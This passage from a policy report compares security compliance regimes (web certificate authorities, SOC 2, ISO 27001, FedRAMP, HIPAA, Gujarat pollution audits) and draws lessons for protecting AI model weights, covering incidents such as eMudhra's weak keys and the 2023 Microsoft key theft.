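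The second set was almost worthless. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, used public information to work out private keys including 4, 56 and 115. In this kind of cryptography, the private key is the number of times software adds a fixed point on a curve to itself to calculate the public key. An attacker can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matches the public key, which takes only four guesses if the private key is 4. A proper private key of the type eMudhra intended can have more than 100 digits, so nobody can find it by trial and error.

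For almost 18 months, anyone could have forged a certificate for any website this way. emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, published an auditor's report on an earlier ceremony. The report confirms that staff followed the script with several people in control, but such a report can be accurate even when the script is faulty.

Public checking did catch smaller mistakes. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, a file in Mozilla's public tracker, records that the company disclosed an intermediate certificate two days late. An outsider also noticed that eMudhra had signed revocation lists for six new intermediates with the wrong keys. The company blamed a manual process without enough checks. Mozilla closed both cases as fixed in 2025, though in hindsight the mismatched keys deserved closer scrutiny.

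On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne used the eight weak keys to sign the message "We have a problem here" and reported them to the browser makers. Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys that day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that users did not have to restart Chrome.

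Nobody found forged certificates in the logs, so people using browsers that require logging were probably safe. Many other programs check neither the logs nor the browsers' block lists, so they remained vulnerable until someone updated them. eMudhra apologised and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026).

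eMudhra also announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Google still had one of its roots to deal with. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google said the company had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would reject certificates under that root if their first log receipt was dated after 16 November. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft withdrew trust too. Removal had a cost for the public, since users told Mozilla that they could no longer load two Indian government websites, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026).

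Public checking worked in this case, but late. An outsider found a flaw that the company had missed, and browser makers reacted within hours. But the weak keys had been recoverable from public certificates for almost 18 months before anyone reported them. The logs also show little about how an authority protects its keys. If a thief had copied a strong key but not yet used it, the logs would look normal.

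### Too much power for browser makers?

On 3 December 2026 Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject any certificate that depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key, a common type of key. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) attributes the change to the greater urgency of moving the web to quantum-resistant cryptography. The rule covers root and intermediate keys but not a website's own key. Hurst counted about one in four unexpired certificates under the affected authorities, though nearly all will expire before the deadline. Their replacements must come from authorities with other types of key.

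Google gave the industry 102 days' notice, whereas American power companies got years to improve their network monitoring. Speed is an advantage when attack methods change quickly, but it depends on a few companies being able to impose rules on everyone else. Chrome has about two-thirds of the browser market, so few certificate authorities can risk ignoring its rules.

Browser makers can use this power even without the Forum's approval. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit in its browser the following year, and other browser makers followed. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* explains that Google went further in February 2025, deciding that a root on Chrome's list could not be used for anything but website certificates, even outside Chrome. This affected companies that used certificates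 from the same authorities to identify their computers to each other. Root Causes' *Client Authentication Deprecation Date Moves Out* notes that this was Chrome's rule, not the Forum's, and that Google later postponed the deadline.

Google also runs a certificate authority, so it regulates its competitors. An authority that loses its place has no independent body to appeal to within the system. Browser makers can reply that they publish their policies, discuss incidents in public and mostly reach their decisions separately. They also have a reason to be careful, because people may switch browsers if too many pages stop loading, though this protects large authorities more than small ones. I would want an appeal process if a similar gatekeeper had power over AI developers.

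### What depends on certificates being public

A website has to show its certificate to every visitor, so its owner loses little when an authority publishes it in a log. That is why outsiders could find Symantec's test certificates and work out eMudhra's keys without entering either company's offices. Model weights are secret, and a thief need not show a stolen copy to anyone, so outsiders would have no log to search for stolen models.

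A browser maker can make a false certificate nearly useless within hours by blocking it, because the certificate works only if the victim's browser accepts it. Nobody can block stolen weights this way, so enforcement against a careless AI developer would have to come before the theft.

A gatekeeper for AI developers, such as a large customer or a supplier of computing power, could use the browser makers' other methods even without a public product. It could insist on public incident reports, reject lenient assessors, and refuse new business while letting existing contracts run out. Letting contracts run out would make it easier to penalise a developer that many people depend on.

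AI developers could also make limited use of append-only logs internally. DigiNotar's investigators could not rely on its records because the intruder had been able to change them. A developer could record every access to its weights in an append-only log and regularly give the log's fingerprint to an outside body. The outside body would learn nothing about the weights, but if an intruder later altered the records, they would no longer match the fingerprint. The log would not reveal access that was never recorded, so someone would still have to test whether anyone could reach the weights without leaving an entry.

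## Cloud services: SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

Anyone can test a website's certificate, but a cloud customer can rarely inspect the provider's data centre or software, so it relies on an outside assessor. AI companies sell most of their products through the cloud, and the credentials they most often display are a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and an authorisation from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. Unlike RAND's security levels, none of these specifies an attacker that the company should be able to stop.

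### What each credential covers

A SOC 2 report contains a company's description of its system and controls, and an accounting firm's opinion on whether those controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria are broad. For example, they include restricting access to data, but each company decides how to do it.

A type 1 report covers a single date and a type 2 report covers a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose a company says it cancels employees' logins within a day of their departure. For a type 1 report, the accountant checks that a suitable procedure was in place on, say, 30 June. For a type 2 report, the accountant also takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks when their logins stopped working. If ten of the 200 people who left kept their access too long, a random sample of 25 has about a one-in-four chance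 of missing all ten.

An accountant who finds a few lapses can still give a favourable opinion and list the lapses in the SOC 2 report. The report is usually confidential, so someone who sees only a SOC 2 logo on a company's website doesn't learn about them.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company chooses which parts of its business to include, lists the risks to them and decides what to do about each one. It must also state which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and explain why it left out the rest. A certification body audits this process and issues a certificate that is valid for three years, during which it does shorter audits. Two certified companies can have very different protections, because one may have accepted risks that the other reduced.

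The scope of a certificate matters for model weights because an AI company could get one for its chatbot service while leaving out its research computers, which may hold copies of the same weights.

FedRAMP has traditionally been more prescriptive, because the government picks the controls from SP 800-53. It has three sets, for services whose failure would do limited, serious or severe harm to an agency. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route to authorisation, which in outline goes as follows:

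1. The provider writes a security plan and hires an approved assessor.
2. The assessor tests the controls and reports the results.
3. The provider makes a plan for fixing the weaknesses.
4. An agency that wants the service reviews the file and authorises the service for its own use.
5. FedRAMP's office, part of the General Services Administration, reviews the file and lists the service as authorised.

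Once one federal agency has authorized a cloud service under FedRAMP, other agencies can rely on the same security assessment instead of starting again. The cloud provider pays the assessor, as it does for SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

### How customers' questionnaires spread SOC 2 and ISO 27001

No general law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Large companies began asking for them because a break-in at a supplier can expose their own data. Before buying, they send the supplier a security questionnaire that may have hundreds of questions. A supplier with many such customers can avoid much of the work of answering by sending them all the same report.

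According to Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report, sales teams race to get one, and everybody moves on once the supplier hands it over. The demand also spreads down the supply chain, because both standards call for a company to check its own suppliers, and the easiest way to do that is to ask for their reports.

In the compliance inequality, B is every sale to a customer who insists on the report. A start-up waiting to sign a large contract has a strong reason to get a report quickly and very little reason to choose a strict accountant. The customer may not mind, because if the supplier is later hacked, the employee who approved the supplier can point to the report.

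### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up that had raised $32 million, promised to get companies through SOC 2 and ISO 27001 in days instead of months, using AI to collect the evidence. An anonymous article published on 19 March 2026, DeepDelver's *Delve*, accused the company of faking much of the work. The article drew on a leaked spreadsheet and hundreds of draft reports, and alleged that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the central charge as fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* adds the accusation that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance.

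According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Similar wording doesn't by itself prove that the reports were fake, since accountants reuse templates and start-ups that rent the same cloud servers have similar controls. Conclusions written before anyone had looked at the evidence would be much harder to defend, because the customer pays for the accountant's independent judgement.

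Karun Kaushik, one of Delve's founders, denied the allegations. The company later replied, "We have never signed an audit report", and argued that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports (Infinity Compliance, 2026). Even if that is true, it does not show that the evidence was genuine, and it shifts much of the blame to the audit firms. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it. WeMoral also reports a class action. None of this is a legal finding against Delve. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, thought the claims were specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

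IANS warns that companies that relied on bad certificates may be legally liable. A start-up that bought a worthless report in good faith may have used it to make promises to its own customers. Those customers had little chance of spotting the problem, since a fabricated report can look just like an honest one to someone who never visits the supplier.

### Delays and unauthorised services

The White House's budget office requires federal agencies to use FedRAMP but has not strictly enforced the rule. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 15 of 24 large agencies did not always use the programme, and one had 90 unauthorised cloud services. In GAO's 2024 review, nine agencies admitted to using unauthorised services in late 2022. One of the nine was the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. Officials at other agencies said some services met special needs and others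 were older than the programme.

The fall from 15 to nine may be real, but agencies supplied the figures themselves, and GAO found that the budget office was not adequately checking them. FedRAMP also relied on each agency to turn down a product that its own staff wanted, whereas a browser blocks a bad certificate automatically.

The number of FedRAMP authorisations that agencies relied on rose by 60% between July 2019 and April 2023, to 1,478, but getting one was slow. Five of the providers GAO questioned complained about waiting for officials to respond, and one heard nothing for several months after asking about its application. Agencies said that providers often arrived unprepared, with incomplete documents. Four providers struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor them, because sponsoring takes staff and money.

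Eight providers gave GAO estimates of their costs, from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The figures are hard to compare because one provider counted only the $367,000 it paid its assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included its own staff and the cost of rebuilding its systems. Two providers also said that assessors did not always understand the process or interpret the requirements consistently. The government issued new guidance in July 2024, and GAO has since closed all three of its 2024 recommendations as implemented (GAO).

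### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's servers, including that of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of government and industry experts, investigated and published a detailed account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

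The hackers did not need anybody's password. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short message that its other services accept as proof of who the user is. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. The hackers obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft considered 46 explanations but had not found out how or when they got it.
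2. The key still worked. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether, after a large outage linked to the manual process for doing so.
3. The key should have opened only consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens, it opened business and government accounts too.
4. The hackers forged tokens and got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

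The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June. The department was able to do so because it paid extra for a log of who had opened which messages and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Customers without the premium service could not see that log. Microsoft disabled the stolen key later that month.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had no automatic alert for old consumer keys. In 2021 it had let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop that the same hackers had already compromised, which gave them a way into its corporate network. It lacked the records to trace the theft. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation, soon realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and did not correct it until March 2024.

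The board supported this harsh verdict by comparing Microsoft with its competitors. Google kept a record of most of the credentials it issued, so it could reject one it had never created. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys, so one stolen key could not open every customer's account. Each of the main technical measures the board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers.

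FedRAMP had authorised the government service that the hackers entered, according to ProPublica. The board found that federal requirements did not consistently include good practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, so an honest assessor could have checked every control without objecting to a seven-year-old key. The key also belonged to a consumer system, which an assessor of the government service may have had no reason to examine.

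The board asked NIST to update SP 800-53 and asked FedRAMP to re-examine widely used services and hold special reviews in especially serious cases. It also wanted CISA to check every year which recommended measures each large provider used and to publish the results, including the names of any that refused to answer. Publication would let customers compare suppliers directly, which a confidential audit report doesn't.

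### Approving GCC High

When the intrusion happened, FedRAMP had been trying for three years to review a more secure Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High). ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it. FedRAMP then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Reviewers agreed to start with email alone, but they never got the detail they wanted, which they said Amazon and Google routinely supplied. FedRAMP ended the talks in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

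John Bergin, Microsoft's representative, blamed FedRAMP for asking for diagrams without setting a standard for them, and called the process a "rock fetching exercise", although FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template. Vague requests can waste a lot of time, as computer makers had found under the Orange Book. But people involved in building Microsoft's cloud services told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map the services, partly because they rested on decades-old code.

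A former reviewer said that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP encouraged such warnings because an assessor may hesitate to criticise a client in writing. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine and stands by its recommendation of GCC High. If the reviewer is right, the official assessment was more favourable than the assessors' real opinion.

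Meanwhile, the product spread, because FedRAMP's rules let agencies use it during the review and other departments took the Justice Department's approval as a good sign. Defence contractors bought it too. When a new director restarted the review in 2024, his team managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. The team found basic problems in how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

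FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a written warning about unknown risks. Its reviewers reasoned that refusing would disrupt agencies that already depended on the product. Microsoft says it never received the critical findings, that it supplied comprehensive documents and that it has met the conditions. The Justice Department official who had pressed FedRAMP to finish the review took a job at Microsoft in 2025, and the company says there was no connection.

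The card networks had the same trouble with Heartland, which they could not cut off without hurting its customers. FedRAMP could have avoided some of this trouble by keeping agencies from using GCC High until the review was over, but the agencies would then have waited years for a product that the Justice Department considered safer than its old data centres.

In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. A Justice Department employee said officials there learned about it from the press. Microsoft says it had told the department before 2020, but acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. The company has since ended the practice.

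### Automated evidence and FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, so it can do few reviews like that one. Its new process, 20x, relies on software that automatically tests a provider's systems before and after authorisation.

The first pilot began in April 2025 and attracted 26 complete applications, but FedRAMP had time to review only 13 of them (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*). After a second pilot, FedRAMP opened the process to cloud providers generally in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). It will stop accepting new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full new process at Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate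 level.

Providers have to meet a list of Key Security Indicators, most of which describe a result. For example, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) says that, wherever reasonable, staff should change a system by installing a new, recorded version instead of altering the live machine, which leaves a history of every change. FedRAMP links each indicator to the related controls in SP 800-53, but *Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that providers now largely choose and justify their own methods.

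FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* sets out the checks required in the second pilot. Providers had to use software to test their computer systems at least every seven days, or every three days for more sensitive services. They had to check anything software could not test, such as staff procedures, at least every three months. An independent assessor then examined whether the tests worked and covered the whole service. Assessors could not rely on screenshots, which show only how a system looked at one moment.

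Frequent tests help a lot with controls that lapse between audits. If someone switches off multifactor authentication by mistake on a random day, the first chance to catch it comes six months later on average with annual checks, and about a day and a half later with checks every three days. Verizon's figures on payment cards suggest that such lapses are common. According to FedRAMP (2026), providers in the second 20x pilot also liked not having to rush through paperwork before an audit.

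A short program that listed every working key more than a year old would have reported Microsoft's 2016 key at once, and again every three days until someone removed it. But someone would have had to think of writing the program and run it on the consumer system as well as the government one. The program would also have missed the flaw that let a consumer key open government accounts, because nobody at Microsoft knew about it.

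Automatic evidence can also be false. If the Delve allegations are true, the company used automation to produce convincing evidence of controls that did not exist. A provider could write a test that nearly always passes, or leave a problematic server off the list of systems to test, so the assessor has to read the code behind the tests and look for missing systems. FedRAMP found that reviews went much faster when assessors had read the code, but assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply and how widely to test. From January 2027 providers will have to include every indicator in a yearly independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

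The pilot rules also required assessors to report their findings without recommending whether FedRAMP should authorise a service. This gives assessors less opportunity to please clients with a favourable recommendation, but it leaves more of the judgement to FedRAMP's small staff. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do that thoroughly, which is partly why the government created a shared programme.

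## What the cases share and where they differ

The last column of this table gives the main reason a firm in each of the eight histories could comply with the standard and still be insecure.

| Case | What prompted the rules | Enforcer | Who checks, and who pays | Sanction | Main gap between compliance and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Card fraud | Card networks, through banks | Approved assessors and scanners; the merchant pays. Small merchants also assess themselves | Fines, loss of card payments | Scanners pass unsafe shops, and controls lapse between audits |
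| Power grid | The 2003 blackout | NERC and regional bodies, under FERC | Regional bodies; electricity users pay | Fines | Many smaller sites need only light protection |
| Defence contractors | Theft of weapons data | Department of Defense; courts in fraud cases | Mostly the contractor; outside assessors, whom the contractor pays, are on hold | Lost contracts, triple damages for false claims | Firms report controls they lack |
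| Chemical plants and pipelines | The 2001 attacks; the Colonial attack | CISA until 2023; TSA | Government inspectors; taxpayers pay | Orders to fix faults, fines | Cyber guidance went out of date, then the chemical law lapsed |
| Nuclear plants | Fear of sabotage, especially after 2001 | NRC | NRC inspectors; plant owners pay through fees | Repairs, fines, shutdown | Real attackers may be stronger than the defined one |
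| Secure computers | Users with and without clearances sharing machines | Government buyers | Government evaluators at first, free of charge; later laboratories, which the vendor pays | Lost sales | The rating may not cover the system as people use it |
| Website certificates | One bad authority endangers every site | Browser makers | Accountants, whom the authority pays; anyone who reads the public logs | Browsers reject the certificates | Audits miss weak keys and routes into the network |
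| Cloud services | Customers' fear of break-ins at suppliers | Customers and federal agencies | Accountants and assessors; the provider pays | Lost sales | The provider often chooses the scope and the controls |

### What made the standards binding

Disasters prompted many of these rules, but quick action followed only where someone already had the authority to impose them. The electricity industry's own rules became binding only after a second major blackout, 38 years after the first, because NERC could not enforce them until Congress acted. TSA already had the authority it needed and issued its first pipeline order within three weeks of the Colonial attack.

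Card networks and browser makers could enforce their standards without a new law because each firm depended on them far more than they depended on any one firm. Government buyers had less power when they badly wanted the product. Agencies weakened their requirements for secure computers when cheaper and newer machines were available, and FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High partly because so many agencies already used it.

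Some industries wanted binding rules for all their members. NERC asked Congress for the power to enforce its standards, and chemical companies lobbied to keep their binding rules. In both industries, a careless company could hurt the others by causing a blackout that spread or by damaging the industry's reputation. A defence contractor loses much less when thieves steal from a rival. More than half of the responses to the Department of Defense's review favoured suspending outside certification.

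Mitch and colleagues similarly found that industry organised first in card payments and electricity, where one weak firm could endanger a shared system. They found that the government took the lead where a failure could be catastrophic for outsiders or where firms held the government's data.

### Who decided what the standard covered

Firms that could choose what a standard covered often chose very little. At first, most power plant owners listed no critical assets, and a company can get an ISO 27001 certificate that leaves out its research computers. NERC later set fixed thresholds, which gave owners less room to argue about which assets counted.

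The boundary of an assessment matters because attackers often start outside it. They entered Heartland through its office network, Target through a supplier's login and DigiNotar through a public web server. Hackers read American officials' email using a key that belonged to Microsoft's consumer service. An assessor who examines only the systems that hold the valuable data can easily miss such routes.

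A safer method is to start with the data and audit every system from which an intruder could reach it. The audit may then cover most of the company, which makes it expensive. A firm can honestly narrow the audit by cutting the connections between its systems.

### Penalties too severe to use

The harshest penalty in several of these regimes is to shut a firm out of the market. Browser makers did this to DigiNotar, a small certificate authority. Large firms got more time or avoided exclusion. Visa let Heartland keep processing payments, and Symantec's customers had more than a year to find another supplier. In both cases, immediate exclusion would have hurt many businesses that had done nothing wrong.

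A penalty that firms don't expect to suffer has little effect on them. If exclusion would cost a firm $1 billion but the enforcer uses it for only one in every hundred violations it detects, the expected cost is $10 million per detected violation, the same as a $10 million fine that is always imposed. The fine is also easier to repeat, or to raise for a second offence. Browser makers took a useful middle course with Entrust by refusing only its new certificates.

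Naming firms publicly is cheaper than either, and it works best where customers can go elsewhere. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists every breach of health records that affects more than 500 people on a public website often called the "wall of shame". NERC, by contrast, withheld the name of the company it fined $10 million.

Mitch and colleagues found that enforcers usually gave a firm time to fix its faults and punished only serious, repeated or wilful violations. This is reasonable if firms do fix the faults, but someone has to check that they have.

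### Health records and the missing inspectors

In American health care, hardly anybody checked whether organisations were following the security rules. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to national rules for protecting patients' records. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must analyse their own security risks and take reasonable measures against them. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights enforces the rules, and in the early years it relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments.

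In 2016 and 2017 the office audited 166 health care organisations and 41 contractors. Only 14% of the health care organisations had substantially met their duty to analyse their risks, and only 6% their duty to manage them, according to Bricker Graydon's *HHS OCR announces results of most recent round of HIPAA audits*. The contractors did slightly better, at 17% and 12%. The office says taking part was voluntary, so the least compliant organisations may have stayed away.

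In HHS (2020), the office's director, Roger Severino, promised to continue enforcement until health care organisations "get serious about identifying security risks". But the office had stopped auditing in 2017 and had not resumed by June 2024.

The HIPAA audits that the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) did carry out were narrow. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that they covered at most 8 of the 180 items in OCR's audit guide. None of the eight concerned physical or technical protection, so an auditor could complete an audit without checking whether a hospital controlled access to its computers. The audits still found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but OCR opened only three follow-up reviews.

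The office blamed a lack of money. It told the inspector general in its reply that it had gone from 130 investigators in 2010 to 91 in 2023, while annual complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401. Complaints per investigator rose from about 88 to about 510, although the totals include civil rights complaints as well as those about health records.

The two offices also disagreed about what happens after a fine. The Office for Civil Rights said that an organisation could pay a penalty instead of agreeing to fix its faults. The inspector general answered that an organisation must still follow the rules after paying. Both points can be true, because the Office for Civil Rights can't force an organisation to fix its faults even though the duty remains. That office had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders.

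In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as implemented. It closed the fourth, on making sure organisations correct their faults promptly, as unimplemented.

### Who should pay the assessor?

Firms choose and pay their own assessors under the standards for payment cards, website certificates and cloud services, and under the Common Criteria. Some assessments in several of these regimes were too lenient, but it is hard to tell whether the assessors wanted to please their clients or missed problems. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, offers better evidence on this question than any of the eight cases.

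Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been hiring auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

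Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
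3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' results.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers made surprise visits to some of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93% of them met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers' readings did not cluster in that range, so the auditors had probably made up many of theirs.

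Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

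The size of the fall is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of breaking the rules.

The trial can't separate the effects of the first three changes because they began together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and the pollution levels auditors reported then jumped. This suggests the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign it at random. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random.

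The new system was easier to run than a similar one for security would be, for two reasons. First, the regulator had real power, and had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Second, engineers could return to a chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare a new reading with the first. Security has no equivalent reading, so a second team would have to repeat part of the audit or attempt a break-in, and might reasonably disagree with the first team.

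Firms can still pay for their own oversight with little harm if they can't choose who receives the money or make payment depend on the result. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, plants pay a fixed price for their audits. American nuclear plants fund most of the NRC's budget through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors.

### Why a sound audit can miss a fatal flaw

Even an honest and skilled assessor may miss the one weakness that a thief needs. Suppose a company has 200 computer systems, five of which have a serious flaw. The assessor picks ten at random and examines each of them perfectly. The chance that the first is sound is 195 in 200. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 194 in 199, and so on, so the chance that all ten are sound is

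195/200 × 194/199 × … × 186/191 ≈ 0.77

The assessor therefore has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong. To bring that below 5%, the assessor would have to examine 90 of the 200 systems. A fresh sample every year helps, but if nobody fixed the five systems, four yearly audits in a row would still miss all five about 35% of the time.

The audit gives quite a good estimate of the average, since 195 of the 200 systems (97.5%) are sound. That rate would be excellent for pollution, where every clean plant is a gain, but a thief who can try all 200 systems needs only one of the five unsound ones.

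Assessors can do better by looking first where they expect trouble, as NRC inspectors did when they designed mock attacks on each plant's weak points. Software can check all 200 systems for a flaw its makers anticipated. Neither method helps much when the flawed system is missing from the company's list, or when nobody has thought of the flaw, as with the weak keys from Infineon's certified chips.

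### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Basic controls are still worth having if they stop common attacks. Cyber Essentials, a British government certification scheme launched in 2014, requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, which an outside body reviews. A higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests.

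The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance than organisations without them. The controls may not explain the whole difference, because firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with. They may train their staff better, keep better backups or have less to steal.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose certification has no effect on claims, and careful firms make one claim per 100 firms each year and careless firms make ten. If every certified firm is careful but only a tenth of uncertified firms are, uncertified firms will average 9.1 claims per 100 firms, and certified firms will make 89% fewer claims per firm.

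The real scheme probably does some good, because its controls block methods that ordinary criminals use every day. To find out how much, an insurer could pay for certification at a random half of the firms that wanted it and compare their claims with those of the other half.

Even a good result would be weak evidence about the theft of model weights, because most insurance claims follow fraud, ransomware or some other loss that the victim notices. A spy who copies a file unnoticed may cause no claim.

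### RAND's four elements

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a working compliance regime needs four elements. The histories include a failure of each:

- Leadership and institutional capacity means the legal power, staff and expertise to run the regime. NERC lacked the power until 2005, and the health department lacked the staff.
- Security requirements tell firms what they have to protect and how well. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went 11 years without an update.
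- Compliance verification means checking whether firms meet the requirements. The Department of Defense took its contractors' word for it, and auditors later found basic controls missing.
- Enforcement mechanisms give firms a reason to comply. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had never expelled a member for breaking its codes.

They add two principles for designing a regime. Requirements should be proportionate to a firm's risks and resources, and the people who must follow the rules should have a say in them. The second principle needs some care, because when industry influenced the NRC's definition of the attacker and the grid standards, it also had a chance to ask for easier rules.

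A regime can have all four elements and still protect firms badly if its verification is poor. The payment card regime has a powerful enforcer, detailed requirements, regular checks and a penalty that merchants fear, yet its scanners certified a shop with many security holes.

Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which approach produces the best security. They also warn against treating the regimes as best practice, since some features came from political compromises.

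The histories offer a few direct measurements, such as the scans of the deliberately broken shop, but none compares break-ins at similar firms with and without a regime. King and Lenox made that kind of comparison for Responsible Care, but they measured pollution. The NRC's mock attacks produced the longest record of how well real sites resisted an attacker, and the agency now plans to stop running them.

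## Draft standards for AI model weights and how companies measure up

An AI developer has less guidance on protecting its model weights than a shop has on protecting card data or a power company has on securing its plants. The most detailed public source is still RAND's 2024 report, which lists the ways a thief might get to the weights and suggests measures for each of its five security levels. In March 2026 a group of security engineers published a draft standard for the highest level. Developers also have their own security policies, most of which set much lower targets.

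### How RAND matched measures to attackers

RAND's 38 lines of attack fall into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen logins, breaking access controls, and bypassing them (for instance, by finding a less secure copy of the weights). The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways of reaching data (such as picking up a computer's electrical emissions), physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing staff.

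Most of these attacks have happened somewhere, and some are mundane. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. Its breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

Experts then helped RAND score each line of attack from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (very feasible) for each of the five classes of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed, or to bring the thief closer to the weights, at an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight lines of attack scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

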